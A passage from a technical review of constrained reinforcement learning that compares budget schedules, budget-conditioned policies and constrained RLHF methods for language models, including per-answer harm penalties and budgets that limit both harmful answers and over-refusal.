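| PPO-Lagrangian with a fixed budget | 0.81 ± 0.08 |

The tightening schedule ended only 0.01 above the fixed budget, well within the noise. It lost most of its high early reward as the limits tightened. A loose start alone therefore does not explain ACPO's lead of 0.07 over that schedule. The second stage is a more likely reason, because it lowers the cost while holding the reward at the level already reached. However, the researchers tested only one tightening schedule, chosen in advance, and a slower one might have done better.

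### Final return and violations during training

Supporters of the two directions measure success differently. Sootla and colleagues emphasise the cost incurred during learning. Yang and Ma and colleagues emphasise the return of the finished policy, and both state that safety during training is not their aim. Simmer's lower cost rate and the self-paced method's higher return can therefore both be real improvements.

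The longer a loose start lasts, the more violations it allows during training. If costs followed the limit in Zhang and Guo's schedule, the agent would incur an average of 12.5 extra units of cost per episode for 1,500 episodes, or about 19,000 units. A run of 10,000 episodes at a fixed limit of 25 allows 250,000 units, so the loose start adds 7.5%. Simmer's schedule reduces the total allowance by 30%, because its limit stays below 25 for most of the run. In both cases, the actual cost also depends on how far the agent exceeds its limits early on.

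In a simulator this extra cost harms nobody, and Yang suggests learning aggressively there before putting a safe policy on a real robot. For a robot that learns on a factory floor, a 30% reduction in training cost may be worth some loss of return. No schedule in these experiments clearly improved both final return and training cost. CarPush1 came closest, though the gains differed there too.

### Why the initial budget might matter

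One candidate is the data the agent collects early. Under a loose limit, it visits more rewarding and more dangerous states, as the drone experiment shows. Most of the learners above discard each batch after using it, so early data can affect the final policy only through what the networks have already learned. An algorithm such as SAC stores and reuses experience, so early data could affect its final policy more directly. None of the schedule experiments above used such a learner, so this remains untested.

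Local optima are a better-supported explanation. In PointGoal2, runs with a fixed limit earned lower rewards and varied more, as would be expected if some got stuck. The toy problem in Yang's thesis shows the mechanism directly, but it was chosen for that purpose. In PointPush1, however, the same two outcomes appeared with and without the schedule, which is a reason not to give the schedule too much credit.

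If multiplier build-up is the explanation, a loose starting budget should help Lagrangian methods, because λ has less far to fall later. The self-paced results fit this prediction, but they fit the local-optimum explanation equally well. Build-up cannot fully explain the benefit, because Zhang and Guo's learner has no multiplier and still did better with a loose start. ESB-CPO also improved on CPO, which computes its multiplier from scratch at each policy update.

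Build-up of λ should affect Simmer most, because λ can fall by at most 10η per update at a budget of 10, compared with 25η at a budget of 25. Simmer's returns were still close to those of the fixed-budget method in most tasks. One possible reason is that its stages are long. If a cost of 60 lasts for 20 updates at a budget of 10, λ needs 100 updates at zero cost to return to its starting value, and each stage lasts 200 epochs. The PID update would also limit the initial rise in λ. A plot of λ during training would help settle the question, but the paper reports only returns, costs and budgets.

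Reward falls for a simpler reason when limits tighten. Even a perfect learner has to move to a lower point on the frontier, as when the four-route robot's best return falls from 10 to 6 as its budget goes from 50 to 5. Ma and colleagues attribute the tightening schedule's weaker final result to this drop, but the fixed-budget run never had a high reward to lose and finished at almost the same level. The drop shows that the early reward came partly from the loose limit. The schedule did not finish below the fixed-budget run, so the result does not show that tightening caused lasting damage.

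### The missing comparison

A direct test would train the same learner from three starting budgets, 10, 25 and 40, to the same final budget, d = 25. All three groups of runs would use the same gains, the same total number of steps and the same long final phase at 25. Researchers would compare the final policies on new episodes and report the training cost separately. Without the long final phase, a difference between groups might mean only that one had less time to adapt.

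None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison. Simmer starts below the final budget and has a fixed-budget control, but no group that starts above. The self-paced method, Zhang and Guo's ablation and the tightening schedule for the four-legged robot all start above the final budget and have no group that starts below. Comparing results across papers is not a substitute, because the learners, tasks and run lengths differ.

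The number of seeds matters as much as the design of the experiment. If half the seeds end with a return of 15 and half with 5, as in PointPush1, an average over five seeds has a standard error of about 2.2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.2. The gap of 0.2 between Simmer and the fixed budget in that task is therefore compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. If a schedule raised the share of seeds that reach 15 from 50% to 70%, a standard test with 80% power would need about 90 seeds per group to detect the change. Detecting a rise to 90% would still take about 20 per group.

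The computation is feasible for a single task. Spoor and colleagues used about 23 processor-core hours for each run of 35 million steps in their frontier study. At that rate, 270 runs would take about 6,200 core hours, roughly a ninth of that study's total.

If the three groups ended differently, two further tests could distinguish between the explanations. When the budget reaches 25, researchers could keep the trained networks but set λ to its value in the fixed-budget runs. If the difference disappeared, multiplier build-up would be the likely cause. They could also keep λ and restart with untrained networks. If the difference remained, it could not come from what the policy had learned earlier.

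*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) lowers the training budget towards the limit that will apply at test time, at a pace that depends on a reward threshold. In a binary-tree task, a higher threshold slowed the tightening and affected performance. The threshold had a weaker effect on the budget in a more complex grid task. This sensitivity test varied how fast the budget fell but did not include a schedule that raised it.

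Other studies vary the budget between runs but keep it constant within each one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared training at a budget of 5 with training at 25, so their two groups also had different final limits. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, similarly tests limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on an actuator-power cost. With CPO, the two tighter limits led to lower reward and less accurate playing. With CUP, the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing on average, although each limit had only three seeds.

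The piano results also suggest a practical problem for any group whose budget starts low and is then loosened. After 5 million steps, both algorithms still had average costs above the limit of 4.32. If the learner never meets d₀, the first phase does not produce a safe policy before the budget is loosened. Sootla and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the schedule. A pilot run should check this assumption at d₀ before the main experiment.

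## Experiments with policies that are told their budget

A budget-conditioned policy receives the budget, or what remains of it, as an extra input. This lets a robot respond to cost already incurred in an episode. It can also let one trained network work under many budgets, whereas the methods described so far mostly need a new training run for each budget.

### When the right action depends on past cost

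Sootla and colleagues give the example of two paths across a hazard zone. Each path stays within the budget, but the two cross on the way to the goal, and a robot that switches paths at the crossing can exceed the budget. The robot's position at the crossing is the same whichever path it took.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot's approach to the crossing has a cost of either 20 or 5, with equal probability. From the crossing, a slow exit has a cost of 5 and a return of 6, while a fast exit has a cost of 20 and a return of 10.

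| Rule at the crossing | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the slow exit | 6 | 17.5 | none |
| Take the fast exit half the time, at random | 8 | 25 | 1 in 4 |
| Take the fast exit only after the cheap approach | 8 | 25 | none |

The third rule needs a memory of past cost. Memory cannot help when the limit is on average cost from a fixed start, and the second rule has the same return and average cost as the third. If the limit applies to every episode, a robot without memory must always take the slow exit, which loses two units of return.

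Sootla and colleagues write that the extra input is often crucial under an average limit too. This overstates its importance for optimal policies, although the input might still make a good policy easier to learn.

Moshe Haviv also pointed out in *On Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1996) that, under an average limit, a plan that is optimal from the start can look wrong when someone re-solves the problem from a later state. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent to yard A or yard B. A shortcut costs 50 in either yard, but it adds 10 to the return in A and only 2 in B. With an average budget of 25, the best plan is to take the shortcut every time in A and never in B, for an average gain of 5. If the problem is re-solved in either yard with a limit of 25, the best plan becomes taking the shortcut half the time. Following the re-solved plans also costs 25 on average, but the gain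 falls from 5 to 3.

### The remaining budget

For an every-episode limit, the robot needs only one extra number. The limit on an episode's discounted cost is

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d.

After t steps, the first t terms are fixed. Moving them to the right-hand side and dividing by γᵗ gives

cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + … ≤ zₜ, where zₜ = (d − c₀ − γc₁ − … − γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁)/γᵗ.

At the first step, z₀ = d. Moving one more cost across gives the update z′ = (z − c)/γ. With d = 10 and γ = 0.9, three steps look like this:

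| Step | z before | Cost | z after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10/0.9 = 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 4 | (11.1 − 4)/0.9 = 7.9 |

Without discounting, z would be 9, 9 and 5. Dividing by γ makes an unused budget grow by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 cost-free steps when γ = 0.99.

This growth is a problem when the benchmark counts undiscounted cost. A discounted budget of 25 with γ = 0.99 allows a steady cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 over 1,000 steps. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested their method with both versions of z. At a nominal budget of 25, the discounted version had an average cost of 253 in Hopper and 274 in Walker2d, compared with 22 and 26 for the undiscounted version. They add that the growth gives the network a much wider range of inputs to learn.

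### Adding the input to existing learners

Sauté RL, an earlier method by Sootla and several of the same co-authors, aims to keep every episode within the limit. It gives the policy z as an input and leaves the reward unchanged until z falls below zero. From then on, every step has a reward of −n, where n is a large constant. Any ordinary algorithm can then train the policy without a multiplier. PPOSaute, the PPO version, appeared in the fixed-budget comparisons at budgets of 5 and 25.

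The penalty is the same whether an episode is 1 or 100 over budget, so it gives a policy that is already over budget little guidance on how to improve. Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe an alternative by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that makes the penalty depend on the size of the violation. The step that exceeds the budget receives a penalty of λ times the entire cost so far, and each further unit of cost adds λ. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, an episode with a cost of 25 has no penalty and one with a cost of 26 has a penalty of 26λ. The penalty therefore still jumps at the budget, and the network that predicts future reward has to learn this jump.

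Sootla and colleagues also added z, the same input that Simmer's schedules use, to Lagrangian methods that limit average cost. On the pendulum task, PPO-Lagrangian had almost no violations with this input, but had trouble converging without it under the same settings. They also tested the PID update on a task where a large fixed hazard lies between the robot and its goal, much like the crossing-paths example. The input again made training steadier and the final policies safer.

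They suggest that z helps because hazards are rare in these tasks. An ordinary learner finds out about a violation only after the episode, while z shows at every step how close the limit is. However, each comparison used only three seeds, and they acknowledge that plain PPO-Lagrangian, which they did not tune, could do better.

In a broader test, Moghimi and Ávila Pires added z to their SAC baseline, kept the limit on average cost, and trained both versions separately for each budget. The table shows average returns over five seeds, with costs in brackets.

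| Task | Budget | Without z | With z |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 5 | −0.4 (15.4) | 6.0 (5.4) |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 0.7 (9.9) | 9.3 (6.3) |
| CarGoal1 | 5 | 35.5 (5.6) | 34.0 (6.1) |
| PointButton1 | 5 | 7.6 (5.2) | 7.7 (5.4) |
| Swimmer | 25 | 168 (6.0) | 21 (10.7) |

In the two harder Goal tasks, adding the input raised the return from almost nothing to a useful level and lowered the cost. It made little difference in CarGoal1 and PointButton1. In Swimmer, the return fell by almost 90%, far more than the uncertainty in either average, which contradicts Moghimi and Ávila Pires's conclusion that the input does not harm performance.

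The input did not reduce the number of over-budget episodes either. In CarGoal1 with a budget of 25, 33% of episodes exceeded it with the input and 29% without. This is unsurprising because a limit on the average does not train the policy to use z to keep individual episodes within budget.

### Penalising only the cost above budget

The main method of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, utility-constrained policies (UCP), changes the constraint as well as the input. If C is the cost of an episode and b its budget, the constraint is

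E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0.

An episode's excess over b cannot be negative, so the average excess is zero only if no episode's cost exceeds b. A policy whose episodes have a cost of 0 or 50 with equal probability meets a limit of 25 on the average cost, but its average excess is 12.5. P3O penalizes only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, which is zero for this policy.

Training works as follows:

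1. Draw a budget b from 0, 1, 2, …, 30 and set z = b.
2. Run an episode, subtracting each cost from z. The policy receives the state and z.
3. Predict the distribution of future cost as 100 equally likely values. Average the amounts by which these values exceed z.
4. Update the policy on predicted return minus λ_b times this average excess, and divide the result by 1 + λ_b.
5. Change λ_b by η times the measured excess minus a small tolerance ε, keeping it at zero or above.

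Suppose the remaining budget z is 10 and the future cost is equally likely to be 0 or 16. The average future cost is 8, which is within the remaining budget, but half the time the cost exceeds that budget by 6. The average excess is therefore 3, and the policy's penalty is 3λ_b, where λ_b is the multiplier for budget b. Each of the 31 budgets has its own multiplier.

Without the tolerance ε, λ_b could never fall, just as an ordinary multiplier cannot fall at d = 0. In CarGoal1 at a budget of zero, the return was 13.3 with ε = 0, 26.2 with the standard ε of 10⁻⁶ and 28.4 with ε = 10⁻⁴, while the cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.8. At a budget of 25, the three returns were within about one unit of each other.

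This is direct evidence that multiplier build-up can ruin a policy under a tight budget. It is surprising that 10⁻⁶ was enough, because with plain gradient steps it would take a million violation-free batches to undo the effect on the multiplier of an average excess of 1 in one batch. An adaptive optimiser could explain it, because it enlarges small gradients.

### Return as the budget input varies

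After training, the designer sets the budget by choosing the first value of z. The table shows the return of the same trained UCP networks under four budgets, with costs in brackets.

| Task | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.2 (1.5) | 30.1 (2.2) | 32.2 (6.4) | 33.3 (11.0) |
| PointGoal2 | 1.0 (2.8) | 3.9 (4.4) | 7.6 (7.5) | 10.2 (15.4) |
| PointButton1 | 1.4 (2.4) | 6.3 (3.3) | 10.5 (8.2) | 13.4 (15.7) |
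| CarCircle1 | 22.2 (0.3) | 22.3 (0.6) | 22.5 (2.8) | 22.6 (8.1) |
| Ant | 3,290 (0.9) | 3,285 (5.7) | 3,239 (15.7) | 3,089 (24.8) |

Return rose with the budget in all sixteen navigation tasks. In CarGoal1, each extra unit of budget added about 0.78 to the return for budgets between 0 and 5, 0.21 between 5 and 15, and 0.11 between 15 and 25. A designer can measure this trade-off with one trained network, whereas Spoor and colleagues trained with 25 fixed multipliers per task to draw their curves. Like those curves, the measured trade-off describes one learner, not the task.

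In Ant, a larger budget reduced the return. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that robots in the velocity tasks tended to run too fast early in the episode, use up the budget, and then slow to a safe speed. They suggest that this change of pace destabilizes the robot. As in the fixed-budget experiments, any real decline must come from training.

At a budget of 25, UCP's average cost was below 18 in all sixteen navigation tasks, and its return was higher than that of all seven OmniSafe baselines in each one. In CarGoal1, for example, its return was 33.3, while the highest baseline return was 22.3, at an average cost of 29.9.

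Much of this lead comes from the underlying learner, which UCP shares with the plain SAC baseline. That baseline had a higher return than UCP in thirteen of the sixteen tasks, although its average cost exceeded 25 in eleven. When trained at a budget of 5, it had a higher return and a lower cost in CarGoal1 than UCP had at a budget of 25. The same was true in PointGoal1 but not in PointGoal2.

UCP has a clearer advantage in controlling individual episodes. In fifteen of the sixteen navigation tasks, with a budget of 25, UCP went over budget in a smaller share of episodes than the SAC baseline did. In CarGoal1, the share was 9% compared with 29%, and the over-budget episodes averaged 31 instead of 48. Under the constraint, no episode should go over budget, but a fifth of UCP's episodes in CarGoal2 did.

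For the velocity tasks, the main comparison used UCP's best budget, selected after training, while the OmniSafe methods kept their single budget of 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge this and argue that users would adjust the budget in the same way, but it gives UCP four chances to perform well and the baselines only one.

### Training on many budgets at once

With UCP's constraint, a network that serves every budget usually did better in the navigation tasks than one trained for a single budget. In CarGoal1 at a budget of zero, the shared network's return was 26.2, compared with 9.6 for a network trained only at zero. In PointGoal1, the returns were 20.6 and 1.6. The single-budget networks had slightly lower costs.

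The shared network probably learns how to reach the goal from loose-budget episodes, and it can use this under tight budgets. This supports the idea that experience under a loose limit can help a policy meet a tight one. It does not settle the question about schedules, because UCP alternates loose and tight episodes throughout training.

Training one network on a mix of budgets worked badly with the ordinary limit on average cost. At a budget of 5, the shared network's average cost ranged from 9.6 to 51 across the sixteen navigation tasks. Separately trained networks with the same inputs had average costs much closer to 5 in most of these tasks.

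A likely reason is that the policy receives z but not the original budget b. Suppose one episode started with a budget of 5 and has incurred no cost, while another started with 25 and has incurred 20. Both now have z = 5. They face the same future problem if the limit applies to every episode, but if it applies only on average, they may have different multipliers, and the network has no input that distinguishes them. A simple test would be to give the policy b as well as z.

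The spacing of the training budgets also matters. In CarGoal1, a policy trained on only four budgets (0, 10, 20 and 30) had a return of 0.1 at a budget of 5. The return at that budget rose to 25.4 with 13 training budgets and 30.1 with 31. The four-budget policy stayed within its limit, at a cost of 0.5, but was useless for the task. Its return was also only 1.5 at a budget of zero, which it had trained on, so poor interpolation between budgets cannot fully explain its low returns.

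UCP can also give each kind of cost its own remaining budget and multiplier. In CarGoal2, raising only the hazard budget from 0 to 25 increased the return from −0.3 to 2.4, and raising only the budget for moving vases increased it to 6.6. Raising both increased it to 13.3, probably because useful routes often involve both kinds of cost.

### Dividing a budget among possible outcomes

Subtracting each cost from z suits a limit on every episode, but under a limit on the average, it can stop the robot from incurring more cost where doing so is most useful. In the two-yard example, z would be 25 in both yards, but the best plan needs 50 in yard A and none in yard B.

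Budgeted decision processes handle this by allocating the budget across possible next states. Boutilier and Lu introduced them in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2016), which uses a dynamic programme to calculate how much expected cost to allow in each one. For the yards, it would allocate 50 to A and 0 to B, which averages 25. With the allocation as part of the state, re-solving in yard A gives the original plan again. Carrara, Leurent and colleagues extended the idea to continuous states in 2019, with a policy that selects the next budget together with the action. As Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out, these budgets limit expected future cost, whereas z in UCP changes only with the cost actually incurred.

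Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a simpler rule to allocate the budget. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL), first estimates two quantities without looking at the reward. V(s) is the lowest expected future cost from state s, and Q(s, a) is the lowest expected future cost after taking action a there. The policy may take an action only if Q(s, a) is at most the current budget δ. After a move to state s′, the new budget is

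δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ.

Suppose that δ = 25 and an action costs 5. Half the time it leads to a state where a further cost of at least 30 is unavoidable, and half the time to a state where no further cost is necessary. Ignoring discounting, Q is 5 + 15 = 20. Plain subtraction would leave a budget of 20 in both states, which is too little in the first. The new rule adds δ − Q = 5 to the minimum further cost in each state, which gives 35 in the first and 5 in the second, for the same average of 20.

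Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, if the starting budget is feasible, any policy that follows this rule has an expected cost within the limit. They also prove that the robot always has at least one permitted action. The rule uses no multiplier that could oscillate or build up. In practice, the guarantee depends on accurate estimates of V and Q.

The rule can be too strict, as they acknowledge. It moves budget to where cost is unavoidable, not to where reward is high. In the two-yard example, V is zero in both yards, so each gets 25 and the rule forbids the shortcut in both. The rule also forbids mixtures that include an action above the budget, so the two-route robot with a budget of 25 could never take the direct route, and its return would be 6 instead of the optimal 8. In their grid-world test against an exact linear-programming solution, the loss of return was small and shrank as the robot's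 movements became less random.

### Learning many budgets from recorded data

BCRL learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes (offline reinforcement learning). It labels each recorded step with a random budget that is at least Q(s, a), so the same data can train the policy for many budgets.

The constrained decision transformer, also from 2023, treats control as sequence prediction. It predicts the next action from a target return, a target cost, and the recent states and actions. The targets fall as reward and cost accumulate during an episode. A designer changes the budget by changing the initial cost target.

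Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, bring in the budget only when the robot plans. Their method, TREBI, trains a diffusion model, which generates whole sequences of states and actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. At each decision, the planner steers this process towards plans with a high value of

R − n max(0, C − z),

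where R and C are the plan's return and cost, and n is a fixed penalty coefficient. The robot takes the first action, updates z by the rule derived above, and plans again.

Lin and colleagues say that, in theory, TREBI keeps every episode within the limit b with probability one. This requires an infinite penalty, but the working algorithm uses a finite penalty n. Under their error bound, the true cost can also exceed b where the data are sparse. On the pendulum, raising n helped at first, but setting it to 10,000 made both the return and the violations worse because it disrupted the denoising process.

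The TREBI experiments used budgets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a maximum set for each task. TREBI generally had fewer violations than four baselines and a competitive return, even though it was trained only once and two of the baselines were retrained for each budget. The baselines were most likely to have serious violations at low budgets. One of them, BCORLE(λ), gives the policy λ as an input and searches for the value that matches a budget. That search would fail on the four-route robot at d = 25, because the robot's cost jumps from 40 to 10 as λ rises.

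Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with four other offline methods that accept different budgets. The table shows average normalized returns, with cost as a multiple of the limit in brackets.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive driving, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.42 (0.80) |
| CAPS | 0.36 (0.76) | 0.57 (0.86) | 0.38 (0.54) |
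| CCAC | 0.41 (3.18) | 0.54 (1.07) | −0.06 (0.07) |
| LSPC | 0.34 (1.10) | 0.60 (1.01) | 0.74 (1.24) |
| BCRL | 0.38 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.67) | 0.69 (0.81) |

BCRL's average cost was within the limit in all 28 tasks that the main results list individually. The decision transformer exceeded the limit in 12 of them but had higher returns in the first two groups. BCRL used only 57% of the allowed cost in Safety Gymnasium, so some of the difference in return may come from it staying well below the limit.

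These figures combine three cost limits, so a low cost under a loose limit can hide a violation under a tight one. In PointButton1, BCRL's normalized cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results were probably far over the limit. Separate scores for each limit would better show how well the policy stays within the limit it is given.

### Budgets outside the training range

None of these experiments clearly tests a budget outside the range used for training. UCP was trained on budgets from 0 to 30 and tested at 0, 5, 15 and 25. Lin and colleagues also tried random budgets, but only between zero and the maximum.

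With UCP, a designer who wants a budget above the training range, such as 60, can safely enter 30 instead, because a policy that keeps to 30 also keeps to 60. This may lose some return, and it is only as reliable as the policy's compliance at 30. No such workaround exists for a budget below the range. If training budgets ran from 10 to 30, the network would still see z = 5 late in some episodes, but never at the start, when the robot still has most of its decisions to make.

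BCRL samples budgets up to the largest discounted cost that the task allows, so its training range has no gap at the top. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore write that it works for any budget. However, a tight budget label can appear only on steps with a low expected future cost. If the recorded episodes contain few such steps, the policy has little data to learn from at that budget, even though the budget is within the sampled range.

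TREBI has no range of training budgets, but its data restrict the budget in a similar way. Its theorem requires the share of recorded episodes within budget to be at least e^(−ε), where ε caps the KL divergence between the planned episodes and the data. With ε = 3, at least 5% of the recorded episodes must be within budget. For a tighter budget that only 1% of recorded episodes meet, ε would have to be at least 4.6, which allows the plans to differ more from the data and weakens the bound on lost return.

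Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation, which Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses unseen budgets most directly. It estimates value functions for budgets the learner has not tried and trains the policy on those estimates. They report that it adapts to new limits without retraining. A stricter test for any of these methods would leave out the tightest budgets during training, then measure return, average cost and the share of over-budget episodes at each one.

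## Experiments on language models

Language-model training fits the constrained problem with few changes. The prompt is the start state, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The episode ends when the answer is complete. One network, the reward model, scores how helpful the answer is, and another, the cost model, scores how harmful it is. The aim is to train the most helpful language model whose average harm score stays within a budget.

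The language model experiments use another network, the cost model, to estimate cost, whereas the simulator experiments counted recorded events. The budget is therefore only as meaningful as the cost model's scores.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. With a single ranking, each labeller has to decide how much harm outweighs how much help. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split this judgement in two. Their procedure, which they describe as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF, has four steps:

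1. Crowdworkers label each answer safe or harmful. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories.
2. They rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train the cost model.
4. PPO-Lagrangian trains the language model on the two scores.

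Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall ranking.

The safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale. Training treats 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that an answer with cost C is harmful, so a cost of 5 means about 99%, a cost of 0 means 50%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. These costs can be negative, unlike those in the earlier experiments, and the budget can be negative too.

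The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

λ ← λ · exp(αλ(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. This keeps λ positive without clipping, but it also makes a small λ slow and a large λ fast. With α = 0.04, as in the last two training rounds, and a cost that stays 5 over budget, the formula takes about 46 updates to raise λ from 0.1 to 1, then only six more to take it past 20. A long safe period can therefore leave the penalty slow to return, while a persistent violation can make it run away. The published settings include no cap on λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also take images as input.

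Dai, Pan and colleagues set the budget to 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, and 2.45% for the model after the third round. Human raters also found the final model more helpful.

It is unclear how much of this came from the stricter budget, because each round also had a new starting policy, a newly trained cost model and a different mix of prompts, including attacks that researchers had devised against the previous model. A cost of −3 from one cost model does not necessarily mean the same as −3 from the next.

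The Safe RLHF paper also compared its first round of training with training that used a fixed penalty coefficient, testing seven values between 0.01 and 100. Coefficients of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those of Safe RLHF.

Theory does not predict that last result. RLHF also penalises drift from the starting model, which leaves one optimal policy for each coefficient. A coefficient fixed at λ* should therefore lead to the same policy as a multiplier that settles at λ*. Either the best coefficient lay between the values on the grid, or a changing λ helped the learner during training. A run with the coefficient fixed at the multiplier's final value would distinguish the two explanations.

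### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

Dai, Pan and colleagues originally stated the goal as a cost of at most zero for every answer, but replaced this with a limit on the average cost because the stricter rule is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Peng, Guo and colleagues call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a budget of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

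Negative costs make this problem worse. By the cost model's own probabilities, the first answer is almost certainly harmless and the second almost certainly harmful, so about half the answers are harmful. Yet the average cost of −2.5 corresponds to only an 8% probability of harm. Lowering the cost of an already harmless answer prevents no harm, but it lowers the average and so allows another harmful answer within the budget.

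The mix of prompts also affects how strict the limit is, just as the distribution of starting states does in a finite task. Suppose the budget d is zero and answers to ordinary prompts have a cost of −5. Answers to dangerous prompts can then have an average cost of up to 5 if half the prompts are ordinary, and up to 15 if three quarters are. A team that adds ordinary prompts to its training data therefore loosens the limit on answers to dangerous ones without changing d.

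Rectified policy optimisation (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, penalises max(0, C) for each answer, so a negative cost earns no credit. In each batch:

- Answers with a cost of zero or less train the model on helpfulness alone.
- Answers with a positive cost train it on reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ.
- λ rises by a step size times the batch average of max(0, C), up to a cap.

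That average is never negative, so λ cannot fall. The same feature reduced UCP's returns at a budget of zero until its designers added a small tolerance. RePO is less exposed to this problem because λ does not affect the training signal from safe answers.

The table shows results for two starting models. The cost and helpfulness scores come from the same kind of learned models that guided training.

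| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Answers with cost of 0 or less | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF result for Llama3.2-3B clearly shows low-cost answers compensating for high-cost ones. The average cost was almost 7 below the limit, although nearly a quarter of the answers exceeded it. The safety rates based on GPT-4's ratings are much lower throughout, partly because they cover answers to a different set of prompts.

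It is less certain how much of RePO's lead comes from the per-answer penalty. With Llama3.2-3B, RePO also had a far lower average cost, and a stricter budget might have given Safe RLHF some of the same improvement. With Alpaca-7B, the average costs are close, which makes the drop in unsafe answers from 9.4% to 3.9% more informative. However, that comparison used a Safe RLHF model released by its developers, so the training conditions probably differed.

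Other successors change the constraint or how it is enforced. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted multiplier.

### Budgets for harm and over-refusal

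A model can reach a low harm rate by refusing everything. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) therefore sets two budgets for a small model that answers questions about images. The model may give harmful answers to at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. Each budget has its own multiplier. The harm rate counts only harmful requests, so adding ordinary prompts cannot loosen the harm budget.

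The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO uses the result in place of PPO's advantage estimate.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can cancel the multiplier λ. On a harmful request, Han's reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. With the penalty it becomes 1 − (1 + λ)p. Raising λ from 0 to 4 multiplies both the reward differences between answers and the standard deviation by five, so the policy update stays the same. In three runs with this fault, the harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, and harm on new prompts averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% in runs without a budget.

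Exact cancellation requires the reward and the penalty to depend on the same score. When they depend on different scores, λ still changes the balance between them. However, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that with several constraints, all the terms share one standard deviation, so raising one multiplier also changes the relative influence of the others. To avoid this, it standardises reward and cost separately before combining them with the multipliers, and reports that this makes the multipliers more stable.

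The other fault Han found was in the scores. An open 4-billion-parameter model supplied the harm and refusal probabilities. It ranked answers well but overstated refusals. On one set of answers, its average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02. If a scorer's average is too high by b, a multiplier that settles between zero and its cap holds the true rate at d − b, where d is the budget. Here that would be 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which no policy can reach. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model being trained to refuse less, even though it rarely refused legitimate requests.

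A bias in the other direction can leave a budget with no effect, because the measured rate is then within the budget from the start. Han confirmed both effects by distorting the scores without changing their order.

Han corrected the level by fitting an increasing function from scores to labelled rates, using 200 labelled answers for each question. The penalty and the multiplier update used the corrected scores, while the basic reward used the original ones. The table gives averages over three seeds, with reward and cost standardised separately.

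| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of legitimate requests | Final λ for harm and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% | 1.3% | none |
| Both budgets, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 and 2.42 |
| Both budgets, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 and 0.00 |

The corrected version nearly halved harm, which fell in every seed. Over-refusal tripled but stayed well within its budget. It was measured on only 100 prompts, so the increase was about three refusals per run. Han reports over-refusal of at most 2% on a separate set of 400 harmless requests.

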